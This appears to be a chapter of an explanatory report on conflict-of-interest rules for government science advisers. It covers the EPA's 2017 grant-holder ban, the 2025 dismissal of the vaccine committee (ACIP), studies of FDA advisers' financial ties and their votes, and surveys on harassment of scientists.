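On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, issued a directive that barred anyone with an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said this would strengthen members' independence. According to DTN's *EPA Science Board Directive Defeated* (2020), he also wanted "fresh" perspectives, more geographic diversity and more members from state, tribal and local governments. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, supported the directive.

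Pruitt's concern about independence had some basis. A professor whose laboratory depends on EPA money, like Morton Lippmann on the passive-smoking review, has a lot to lose by saying that EPA staff got something wrong.

However, an EPA grant does not normally become more valuable if a committee finds a chemical dangerous. The directive also exempted grant holders who worked for state, tribal and local governments, although they had the same reason to please the agency. It mainly affected universities. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) explains that academic scientists depend on grants, while industry scientists get research money directly from their employers. Competition for EPA grants is also stiff, so the ban excluded many of the people who knew most about the committees' subjects.

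Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, and three scientists sued. Their *Amended Complaint* (2018) objected that the directive kept out grant holders "while allowing persons receiving industry funding to serve". The EPA replied that courts could not review its choice of advisers. A trial judge agreed, but in April 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision, holding that government-wide regulations on advisory committees contain mandatory language that judges can apply (Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020)).

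The EPA also lost in New York, where Judge Denise Cote found the directive "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without an adequate explanation. The agency asked her to leave the ban in force while it looked for a better justification. She refused, according to NRDC, the environmental group that brought the case.

The EPA did not appeal Cote's ruling. In a statement, it conceded only that Pruitt had used the wrong procedure, because a blanket ban required a formal ethics regulation and the agreement of the federal ethics office. It added that the outcome had "no effect on the current composition" of its committees. The ban had lasted about two and a half years, and people who gained seats during that time kept them.

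### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends who should get which vaccines and when. On 9 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 of its members. He said conflicts of interest had damaged public trust and called for a "clean sweep". In a newspaper article, *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (Kennedy, 2025), he wrote that most members had received substantial funding from drug companies.

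His department's announcement did not identify a conflict for any sitting member, as CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, noted in *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*. The department's second reason was that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, including 13 in 2024, so the new administration would otherwise have had to wait years to choose a majority. That is an ordinary political motive, and it would have applied even if no member had ever taken money from a vaccine maker.

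At his confirmation hearing, Kennedy had claimed that 97 percent of the committee's members had conflicts. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traced the figure to a 2009 audit of disclosure forms from 2007. The audit covered every advisory body at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), ACIP's parent agency, and the figure referred to forms with omissions, which do not necessarily indicate a financial conflict.

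Better data on members' conflicts of interest were available. ACIP's chair asks voting members to declare their interests at the start of each meeting and again before any vote. In March 2025, Kennedy's department published 25 years of these declarations online as CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*. If the list had contained damning entries for the 17 members he removed three months later, he could have quoted them then.

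Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Center for Science in the Public Interest counted the conflicts of interest that federal vaccine advisers had declared. The share with a conflict fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*. That is about one person on a committee of 17. The average since 2016 was 6.2 percent (CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*). The Center had earlier exposed industry ties on the 2005 painkiller panel.

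In his article, Kennedy cited a 2000 congressional investigation that found weak enforcement of the conflict rules. The study suggests that this was a serious problem at the time and that the committee had since mostly fixed it. The lead author, Genevieve Kanter, likewise described "substantial progress since the early 2000s" in a statement from the USC Schaeffer Center.

The study counts only what members declared. Some may have hidden payments, and others may have had older research funding they did not need to report. Either could make Kennedy's claim about funding closer to the truth than the 5 percent figure implies. But he made the accusation, and his department could have investigated the members and published its findings.

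### Hostility and closeness to industry

The trade groups accused Rice and Infante of being hostile to industry, while Kennedy accused the vaccine advisers of being too close to it. The trade groups had better evidence, even though Kennedy's accusation should have been easier to prove, since money is a recognised conflict of interest and an opinion usually isn't. The groups quoted testimony, court rulings and a book, all of which an official could check. Kennedy relied on an old investigation and a misread audit.

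The trade groups needed good evidence because they had to persuade someone. EPA staff at least phoned Rice to confirm the newspaper story and looked for signs that she had swayed her colleagues, though they then chose a poor remedy. Kennedy could dismiss the people he was accusing, so nobody had to examine his claim before he acted.

Pruitt and Kennedy also both judged advisers as a group rather than individually. A rule for a whole category is quicker to apply and leaves less room for favoritism, and it makes good sense for advisers who currently receive large payments from a regulated company. It works badly when few people in the category have a real conflict. Recusing members with declared interests from the relevant votes would have solved the problem Kennedy described and kept the committee working.

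### The court case

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued Kennedy over changes to COVID vaccine advice, and in November 2025 they added a challenge to the new committee. In his March 2026 ruling, Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. One member, a professor of management, had published two papers on vaccines, both within months of his appointment.

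Murphy also criticised how Kennedy had chosen the replacements. The department normally took about two years to advertise for candidates, collect references and check for conflicts. Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals, and the whole search took less than four months even by a generous estimate. Because Kennedy said he was removing members over conflicts of interest, he had a particular reason to screen their successors carefully.

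The judge suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken, including an 8–3 vote to end the recommendation that all newborns get the hepatitis B vaccine. He also suspended a January 2026 decision that cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. Officials had made that decision without consulting ACIP, even though Kennedy had chosen its members.

The medical groups had challenged the make-up of the new committee, and Murphy did not reinstate the 17 or decide whether any of them had a conflict. He objected to missing expertise, which is easier for a judge to assess than bias, and did not exclude anyone for criticising vaccines. He acknowledged that some members might have relevant experience that the government had failed to put before him.

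The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. At a hearing on 6 October 2026, some appeals judges had doubts about that part of the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One possible answer is Murphy's prediction, in his ruling, that an unbalanced committee would soon vote on more changes. But he also called the question of harm "a close call". The appeals court could agree that the new committee was unlawful and still think he chose the wrong remedy.

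### The committee in 2026

ACIP held no meetings between Murphy's ruling and the October hearing, and cancelled two. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, blamed the order, saying that Kennedy could not rebuild the committee because the judge might block any new members too. This is only partly convincing, because Murphy had refused to stop the department from appointing a lawful committee and said that striking the right balance was the agency's job in the first instance. The risk of another suspension would be much lower if Kennedy appointed vaccine specialists through the usual process.

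Meanwhile, decisions on vaccines have been delayed. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that nobody was updating federal advice on seasonal respiratory vaccines or considering an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a past president of the American College of Physicians, called these "a Band-Aid" and said the societies lacked the resources to replace ACIP. IDSA Reporter, which belongs to one of the groups suing Kennedy, quoted both in *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026).

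According to Walensky, a new charter that Kennedy's department issued for the committee in June 2026 narrows its role in recommending vaccines and puts more emphasis on other ways of preventing disease. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reported that critics fear the change could let Kennedy restrict access further. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. If it then takes as long to process them as it used to, the committee could be short of members until 2028.

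## Statistical studies of advisers' financial ties and votes

Tesla's supporters, the tobacco companies and Kennedy all assumed that an adviser's outside income or investments would affect the advice. The best evidence on this comes from the FDA's drug committees, whose members vote in public after an official reads out their declared conflicts at the start of each meeting. Researchers who compared thousands of votes with those declarations found a modest link for some kinds of tie, but nobody has shown that the money influenced the votes.

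### Votes at FDA meetings from 2001 to 2008

In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie, Almeida and colleagues studied the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, and the FDA later barred his co-author Sidney Wolfe from voting on Yaz. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a conflict. Counting each attendance separately, 28 percent involved a declared conflict. The recusal rate was about 1 percent.

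The researchers could analyse the votes at 76 meetings about specific products. Removing everyone with a declared tie would not have changed the result of any of them. (The 2005 painkiller meeting, where it would have changed two results, fell outside the study period.)

They also compared individual voters by calculating a relative risk, which is the share of members with a tie who backed the drug divided by the share of members without a tie who did. A figure above 1 means that members with ties were more likely to back the drug. The FDA then hired a consultancy to extend the work. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added later meetings and panels on vaccines and medical devices, for a total of 172 meetings.

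| Declared tie | Lurie and colleagues | Ackerley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| To the product's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| To a competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| To either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data. If the range includes 1, the difference could easily be due to chance. We can learn very little from the 0.74, because only 11 meetings had both a split vote and a voter with a tie to the maker.

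Members with ties to a competitor tended to vote for the product, although their financial interest would predict the opposite. Ackerley and colleagues estimated by simulation that these members would have cast about 82 votes for the products if they had voted like their colleagues without ties. They actually cast 95, a difference that chance would not readily explain. The FDA took such results as evidence that financial ties did not bias the votes. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

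Lurie and colleagues overstated one of their results. They wrote that a relative risk of 1.10 meant a 10 percent greater likelihood, for each person with a conflict, "that the meeting would favor" the drug, and RAPS later repeated this. But the relative risk applies to individual members' votes. If 60 percent of members without financial ties backed a drug, about 66 percent of members with ties would. A difference that small in one member's likelihood of backing a drug seldom changes the outcome of a meeting.

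Ackerley and colleagues also reported that excluding members with ties would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of this difference comes from unanimous votes, where removing anyone shrinks the margin. Taking three people out of a 12–0 vote, for example, cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even though the three agreed with everyone else. When the researchers set unanimous votes aside, excluding members with ties to the maker reduced the margin at 19 meetings and increased it at 18.

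In the larger sample, excluding everyone with a financial tie would have changed seven of 139 results. Six of those changes would have created or broken an even split. The seventh would have reversed a 9–6 vote that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, exceeded its risks for young children.

### Ties to one company or to several

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members who consulted for one drug company from those who consulted for several, since the two groups may have different loyalties. Pham-Kanter later led the study of vaccine advisers' conflicts under the name Genevieve Kanter.

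She reported odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) for members with and without ties. The odds ratio was 1.49 for members tied only to the maker and 1.16, which was not statistically significant, for members tied to both the maker and its competitors. It was 4.97 for members who sat on an advisory board for the maker alone.

If 60 percent of members without ties voted for a drug, these ratios would imply votes in favor from about 69 percent of members tied only to the maker, 64 percent of those tied to both the maker and its competitors, and 88 percent of those on the maker's advisory board. Kanter said at a later conference that the overall difference for members with a tie to the maker was about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC, a health care journal.

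The advisory-board estimate is large but imprecise. Its p-value implies that the true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15. A similar calculation suggests that the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. The study therefore supports a link between exclusive ties and more favorable votes more strongly than it supports the claim that mixed ties are harmless.

Her results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Ackerley and colleagues counted a member with ties on both sides in both categories, which would hide an effect limited to exclusive ties. They also treated a small fee like a large one, and 83 percent of the consulting arrangements in their data were worth $10,000 or less. The FDA had already kept out members whose conflicts it considered too serious, so none of these studies can show how people with the largest stakes would have voted.

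Golec and Cooper (2013), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflicts of Interest*, covered almost the same years as Pham-Kanter and found very little relationship between conflicts and votes. Among expert members, 64.2 percent of those with conflicts voted for approval, compared with 62.6 percent of those without. The gap was much wider among patient representatives, 86 percent to 68 percent, but few of them had declared conflicts and the difference was not quite statistically significant. The institute that published the work had lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline on its board of overseers. Public Citizen also had a position to defend, but both groups used public transcripts that others can check.

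*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a systematic review of 18 studies, found mixed evidence on members' votes. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) measured how common it was for these representatives to have ties to advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. The FDA has paid less attention to this kind of tie.

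### Why a link may not be an effect of money

The main difficulty with all these studies is that companies choose whom to pay. Suppose 100 specialists could sit on a panel, and 60 of them would vote for a new drug on the evidence alone. The drug's maker wants 20 consultants. If it picked them at random, it would expect 12 supporters, but it hires 14, perhaps because doctors who like the drug are more willing to work on it. The consultants would then be more likely than the other specialists to vote for the drug, even though the fees changed nobody's mind.

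Now suppose the company does pick at random and gets 12 supporters, but its fees win over two of the eight doubters.

| | Company hires supporters | Fees change minds |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants in favour before payment | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Consultants who vote yes | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Other specialists who vote yes | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

Hiring two extra supporters produces a gap of 12.5 points, larger than the one Kanter reported. A researcher who could see only the ties and the votes could not tell whether fees had changed minds or the company had hired people who already supported the drug. If fees changed minds, excluding the consultants returns support to 60 percent, its level before anyone was paid, but if the company hired supporters, excluding them leaves a group slightly more hostile to the drug than the profession as a whole.

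The pattern Pham-Kanter found fits either explanation. A doctor who advises only one company may feel loyal to it, or may have turned down its competitors because she prefers its drug. One who advises all the competing companies was probably hired for her general reputation.

The link is much stronger for members of the public who speak at FDA meetings. The 2026 review reported odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 for favourable testimony by speakers with financial conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting. A company has a strong incentive to fly in patients who are already grateful for its drug, so selection could explain most of this link.

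Companies may also choose whom to pay partly for their expertise. RAPS reported that industry had paid 35 of 38 US doctors who had appeared as experts at FDA cancer drug meetings, and that those with more publications and citations tended to receive more. If leading specialists read trial data differently from other doctors, they could also vote differently for reasons unrelated to the payments.

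Lurie and colleagues compared members at the same meeting, which controls for differences between drugs but not between people. A stronger study would track whether the same advisers' votes changed after a company began or stopped paying them. It would still have to account for the possibility that an adviser took the work because she had recently come to like the company's drugs.

### Comparing votes with later decisions

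Golec and Cooper (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest and Voting Relative to Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the selection problem by examining which members voted correctly. One benchmark for a correct vote was the FDA's final decision. When the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts were about 40 percent less likely than others to have voted against it.

This is weak evidence that they were right. The FDA hears the committee's vote before it decides, and it can make mistakes, as it arguably did with Vioxx. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) also found that the FDA leans towards approval when it departs from its advisers' recommendations. A member biased towards approval would therefore look more accurate by this measure.

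Their second benchmark was the stock market, on the theory that a vote that surprises informed investors is probably wrong. Members with and without conflicts were equally likely to disagree with the market. But investors try to predict what a committee will do and may take its members' leanings into account, so a vote they expected can still be a bad one.

Cooper later co-wrote *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), which shows that the link between conflicts and votes for approval depends on how a conflict is defined. The link was weakly positive under the FDA's narrow definition and negative under a broader one. The article also examined a law that sharply limited conflicts on the committees. After the law, members' average expertise fell and votes for approval rose, whereas supporters of such limits usually expect these votes to fall.

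The fall in expertise is a drawback of strict rules, if the measure is sound. It is less certain that the law caused the rise in approval votes, because Congress passed it in 2007, the same year the FDA stopped asking members to announce their votes one after another. People may vote differently when they can't hear their colleagues' votes first.

### Payments after the vote

An adviser with no financial ties on the day of a meeting may still hope for work later. In *Hidden conflicts?*, an investigation for *Science*, Piller (2018) looked at 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competing firms. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

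The medical ethicist Carl Elliott told Piller that such payments were a way of "postponing your reward". But the totals include research money that doctors could not spend on themselves. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who voted for AstraZeneca's anti-clotting drug Brilinta, said that over $1.9 million listed under his name had gone to Duke University for a study whose safety data he helped oversee.

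Piller examined only approved drugs, so his figures cannot show whether a favourable vote leads to more money than an unfavourable one. A study of advisers on ten skin treatments found that later payments averaged more than $47,000, and that for most of the drugs, payments from competitors outnumbered those from the maker (Medical Xpress' *Study finds FDA dermatology advisors receive payments following drug approvals* (2019)). This pattern is easier to explain if many companies wanted the same specialists than if the payments were rewards for approval, though it could also arise because a drug usually has several competitors and only one maker.

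The investigation also raises doubts about the vote studies. Piller checked journal articles by the 17 highest-paid advisers for funding they had at the time of the meeting or shortly before. Eleven had acknowledged support from competitors of drugs they reviewed, and five of these had also received money from the maker of a drug they reviewed. The FDA had announced none of these ties. KFF Health News found more undisclosed payments to members of a panel that reviewed TriClip, an Abbott heart device. Studies based on announced conflicts would count such people as having no ties, which would usually make any real difference between advisers with and without ties look smaller.

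### The charges against safety critics

Companies and their supporters have often accused critics, including Cummings, Benowitz and Buse, of having ties to a competitor. The vote studies give these accusations little support. In Lurie's and Ackerley's samples, members with competitor ties were, if anything, more favorable to the product. Golec and Cooper found that members tied to the maker and those tied to a competitor voted for approval at the same rate, 65 percent.

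But the drug results don't clear an adviser like Henningfield of bias, because the incentives in the tobacco and Tesla cases are different. A drug company's consultant may work on products that will later need the same committee's approval, so she may benefit from a lenient standard, while makers of nicotine gum and lidar can gain from strict rules on cigarettes and Autopilot. Researchers also could rarely tell how closely two drugs competed, because after 2002 the FDA almost never named the competitor.

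The other common charge is that a critic has already made up their mind. None of these studies records whether members had criticised a product before voting on it, and the closest evidence concerns advocacy. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a working-paper version of Cooper's 2019 article, found that votes for or against approval were more strongly associated with links to advocacy groups than with financial ties. In their 2013 report, Golec and Cooper found that consumer representatives were 22 percent less likely than experts to vote for approval, and patient representatives 34 percent more likely. Both groups join a panel to represent a point of view, so their votes are weak evidence of how a scientist who has published a critical paper would vote.

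Even for published critics, votes alone would not show bias, because a scientist who has found a serious danger in a drug should probably vote against it. A more useful study would look at meetings where important new data had appeared since the critics and supporters published their views, and see which of them changed their minds. Sanjay Kaul would be a good person to start with, because he kept advising on anti-clotting drugs after Lilly accused him of bias, and researchers could compare his votes and reasons with those of his colleagues.

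## Experiments and surveys on accusations and threats

Even a false accusation can make people stop trusting an adviser's advice, or convince the adviser that giving it is not worth the trouble. Psychologists have studied the loss of trust by showing readers short attacks on scientists. Evidence on whether experts stop advising comes mainly from surveys and interviews in which researchers describe the abuse they received and what they did next.

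### Alleged conflicts and alleged fraud

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues asked 439 US college students to rate scientific claims from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). The researchers invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that few students would already have an opinion. In one claim, a Dr. Martinez of the University of Oklahoma said that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

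Each student rated 12 of these claims, six alone and six with a sentence attacking the scientist or the research. Some students read, for example, that Martinez's study had no control group, and others read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. The researchers mixed in 12 other claims to disguise the purpose of the study. They measured how far each attack moved the ratings from the average for the same claim on its own. They then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel, who were more typical of the US population.

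The table shows the average loss of support, in points on the six-point scale.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a poor university | 0.07 | 0.07 |
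| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

A financial conflict lowered ratings about as much as a flawed study or faked data, while attacks on the scientist's competence had no statistically significant effect. This surprised the researchers, who had expected readers to care most about problems with the evidence. In an earlier experiment of theirs, such ratings predicted which of two prescription drugs people would choose, which suggests that the ratings have practical consequences.

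Barnes and colleagues concluded that an alleged conflict of interest "may be just as influential" as alleged fraud. Their results are compatible with that but don't prove it. Among students, an allegation of faking earlier data lowered a scientist's score by 0.2 points more than an alleged conflict did, a difference that narrowly missed the study's strict test for significance. A larger sample might well show that alleged fraud does more harm.

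The results also don't show that readers were irrational, because a consultant's finding that his client's product prevents cancer deserves some suspicion. It is more worrying that readers gave his consulting fees as much weight as the lack of a control group, since without one the claim would have almost no support, whoever made it.

The experiment is less informative about safety critics because Martinez praised a product and took money from its maker, whereas companies usually accuse critics of ties to a competitor. Readers of that accusation have to work out how the critic would benefit, and they may find it less persuasive. None of the six attacks concerned a scientist's published opinions, so the experiment does not test a prior-opinion conflict.

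It suggests that casual readers of CropLife's letter about Peter Infante might have reacted more to his work for plaintiffs suing Monsanto than to the judges' criticism of his testimony. But a judge's finding is more specific than a reputation for sloppiness, so readers might treat it more like a flaw in the evidence.

### Replies and admissions

The scientists in Barnes's experiment had no chance to reply. Other experiments give some idea of what might help an accused adviser.

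In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, readers rated a scientist's trustworthiness after someone else had disputed the scientist's claim. The average rating was 6.32 when the person disputing it had a vested interest and 6.05 when they did not, a very small difference. Their expertise mattered more, with ratings averaging 6.54 when it was in an unrelated field and 5.83 when it was relevant. Only readers with greater scientific literacy responded to the person's interests or expertise. An adviser under attack may therefore gain more by showing that the accuser has misunderstood the science than by pointing out the accuser's vested interest.

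Another option is to admit a fault. *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two studies, with 702 participants in total, in which people had more trust in researchers who criticised their own work and promised to reform it. The second study suggested that most of the difference came from people losing trust in researchers who did not criticise themselves. Researchers who rejected reforms also lost trust.

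These admissions were about research methods, so the finding may not apply to financial conflicts of interest. If it does, an adviser who acknowledges a shareholding and offers to sell it should fare better than one who denies that there is a problem. In the menthol case, the FDA denied the problem, insisting that its advisers had no conflicts to waive.

Neither experiment tested a reply to an accusation of a conflict of interest. A suitable test would show all participants the same accusation, then show different groups a denial, a record that the adviser had already declared the interest, proof that the adviser had sold it, or nothing.

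### From readers to officials

Barnes's participants had never heard of the scientists and spent little time on each one. The researchers excluded 21 adults for finishing the survey in under four minutes, less than ten seconds per claim. By contrast, an official can ask for financial records, phone the adviser and consult a lawyer, and may have known the adviser for years.

Technical staff may also weigh the evidence differently. Barnes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scientists judging a researcher's credibility cared much more about the quality of the methods than about who paid for the work. That earlier study used a different measure, so the scientists' training may not explain all of the difference.

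Officials also have to decide whether to keep an adviser, whereas readers in the experiment only judged whether a claim was true. An official may think the accusation is nonsense and still remove the adviser because she expects the public or her superiors to believe it. In that case, experiments on the public are relevant to her decision even if we can't learn anything from them about her own beliefs.

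Some officials also have to decide quickly. The FDA staff who excluded Sanjay Kaul had received an allegation and thought they had no time to check it, which put them in much the same position as Barnes's readers.

### How common attacks are

In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had talked to the media about COVID-19, most of them in Britain, Germany and the United States. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021) reported that 15 percent had received death threats and 22 percent threats of physical or sexual violence. A few had suffered physical attacks. According to Times Higher Education, more than 40 percent reported emotional or psychological distress, and 30 percent thought their reputations had suffered.

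A later survey by the journal *Science* covered COVID-19 researchers more generally. Of the 510 who answered, 38 percent reported at least one type of attack, according to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment*. Two had moved to a safe house. The share reporting attacks was higher in *Nature*'s survey, at 81 percent, probably because scientists who talk to reporters are more visible.

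The largest of these surveys took place in Germany in late 2022. Marcinkowski, de Haas and Kohler (2025), in *Flight or flight?*, randomly selected 50,000 email addresses of researchers who had recently published journal articles. Their invitation reached 43,800 people, of whom 4,312 (9.8 percent) completed the questionnaire. Among those who had commented publicly on COVID-19, about 15 percent had faced hostility at least once after appearing in the news media, about 30 percent after commenting online, and 29 percent after speaking at events. "Hostility" included insults, so these figures don't measure how many scientists received serious threats.

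Surveys on tobacco, where companies have a direct interest in silencing critics, have been much smaller. For *'To be honest, I'm really scared'* (2022), Matthes, Zatoński and colleagues received answers from 23 campaigners, researchers and others working against tobacco in poorer countries. The team circulated the survey through its own contacts and gave no response rate. Seventeen of the 23 said that they or someone else in their country's anti-tobacco community had experienced intimidation. Five had personally faced legal threats or legal action, and two had faced physical violence or intimidation.

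One notorious case could lead everyone in a country to answer yes, so the figure of 17 out of 23 does not show how often people were intimidated themselves. Matthes and colleagues also defined intimidation as anything that makes a person feel frightened or threatened. That includes hostile newspaper articles, some of which may have made fair criticisms.

The same group later interviewed 29 campaigners and researchers from around the world for *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder* (Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore, 2023). One participant described receiving "hundreds of threatening messages" after discussing e-cigarettes on television. The interviews do not establish whether e-cigarette users sent the messages or someone organised them. Participants considered online harassment over e-cigarettes a growing problem. A tobacco company had threatened another researcher's job, much as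 SmithKline Beecham proposed to complain to John Buse's superiors.

The reaction to one e-cigarette study included both abuse and an ordinary scientific complaint. After *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the study in January 2015, the researchers received a flood of name-calling emails, according to Claims Journal (2019). Three months later Clive Bates, a British consultant and campaigner, and Konstantinos Farsalinos, a Greek cardiologist, sent the journal a 14-page complaint asking it to retract the paper. About 40 researchers and vaping advocates signed a petition in support. Some of them, or their organisations, had received money that originally came from tobacco or vaping companies. This funding was a reason to read the complaint sceptically, but unlike the emails, the complaint challenged the study's accuracy and went to editors who could correct the record.

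Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues (2024) reviewed 64 articles, blogs and other sources, published between 2000 and 2021, on intimidation of advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food sectors. Half described attempts to discredit someone publicly, 14 described legal threats or lawsuits, and six described violence or threats of violence. In the most serious case, in Nigeria in 2012, gunmen raided the home of a campaigner who had criticised the tobacco industry in the media, and two men died. Nobody has established who was behind the raid. The review counts publications, so it cannot show what proportion of researchers have been intimidated.

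### Who answers and who is missing

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Nature survey on experiences of harassment and abuse*, Kevin McConway, a statistician who had answered *Nature*'s questionnaire himself, said that scientists who have suffered abuse may be more likely to respond because the subject matters to them, or less likely because the abuse has put them off anything to do with the media.

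An invented example shows how these biases interact. Suppose 1,000 scientists comment publicly on a new drug and 300 of them receive threats. Sixty of the 300 give up public work and disappear from the mailing lists, so a survey goes to the other 940. Of those who received threats, 20 percent reply, compared with 10 percent of the rest. With 48 replies from threatened scientists and 70 from others, 41 percent of respondents report threats, when the true figure is 30 percent. The survey also misses everyone who quit, a fifth of the threatened scientists.

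If 200 had quit instead of 60, the share threatened in the same survey would be only 22 percent. A survey can therefore exaggerate or understate how common threats are, but one that leaves out people who have quit will always understate how many people quit because of threats.

*Nature* sent its questionnaire partly through science media centres, which connect journalists with experts, so it could easily have missed scientists who had stopped talking to journalists. The German survey was better in this respect because it invited authors whether or not they dealt with the media. But it could not reach many people who had left research, and about 90 percent of those it reached never finished it. Matthes and colleagues heard informally that some people were too scared to take part in the tobacco survey.

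The review by Evans-Reeves and colleagues has a similar problem. Its sources describe researchers fighting back more often than withdrawing, but researchers who fight back tend to publicise what happened to them, while those who quietly change research topic may leave no record for a reviewer to find.

### Withdrawal from public work

Eight of the 23 people in the 2022 tobacco survey, or 35 percent, said they avoided certain activities or statements because they feared the consequences. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 19 to 55 percent. Holding back is also different from leaving advocacy, since an advocate who stops naming companies may continue to campaign for a smoking ban.

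The later interviews include clearer cases of withdrawal. One team abandoned a project after hearing that it was under surveillance, because it could not keep its people safe. Another participant described a "very important researcher" who had faced repeated threats, and had not heard of that researcher's work since. Intimidation can therefore end a project and perhaps a career, but these accounts do not establish how often it does.

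*Nature*'s survey found that scientists who faced frequent attacks were less willing to talk to the media in future. McConway thought the attacks probably caused some of this reluctance, but noted that these scientists may have differed from the others in other ways, such as the topics they discussed. Marcinkowski and colleagues reported that scientists in the *Science* survey who had experienced hostility were more likely to block people on social media or stop reading comments than to turn down publicity.

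Scientists in the German study rated how serious a threat hostility was and how well staying out of public view would protect them. About a third rated the protection higher than the threat. Their willingness to speak publicly averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 among the 60 percent who rated the threat higher. This difference accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in willingness.

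The study's results give limited support to the warning in its abstract that hostility may cause scientists to withdraw. Scientists who had faced hostility online, or had heard of attacks on colleagues, felt more threatened, which on average placed them closer to the group that was more willing to speak. However, the statistical model allowed hostility to affect willingness only through the two measured beliefs, so it would not have detected whether some scientists had stopped giving interviews simply because they were exhausted.

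Its findings about bystanders are more useful. More than 80 percent of respondents had heard of attacks on scientists at other institutions, and hearing of such attacks predicted how threatened they felt better than anything else, including being attacked themselves. A widely reported case, such as the threats to Mary Cummings, could therefore worry many experts who never receive a threat.

Scientists who had faced hostility at a public talk had less faith in withdrawal than those who had not. They may have learned that they could cope, or people who believed in withdrawal may have already stopped giving talks.

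Other research suggests that scientists react to attacks in different ways. In a representative survey of German scientists, many of those who had faced attacks became more active in public afterwards. Clemens Blümel of the German Centre for Higher Education Research and Science Studies presented the survey at an event described by the research blog Elephant in the Lab.

Mede and Volk (2026), in *Public backlash against science communicators*, interviewed 15 university communications staff in nine countries in 2023. Such staff may know about scientists who have stopped appearing in public and would never answer a survey about media work. All 15 knew of or suspected self-censorship by scientists, but they seldom described it as total or permanent. One Swedish researcher announced that he would stop studying COVID-19 but continued to write opinion articles and speak at public events. An Australian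 researcher stopped taking part in community events.

Mede and Volk included only interviewees who had encountered hostility themselves or at their institutions, so the interviews are better evidence of the forms that withdrawal takes than of how common it is. Some interviewees noticed that the most visible scientists were those most willing to put up with abuse, so a television audience would see little sign of the scientists who had stepped back.

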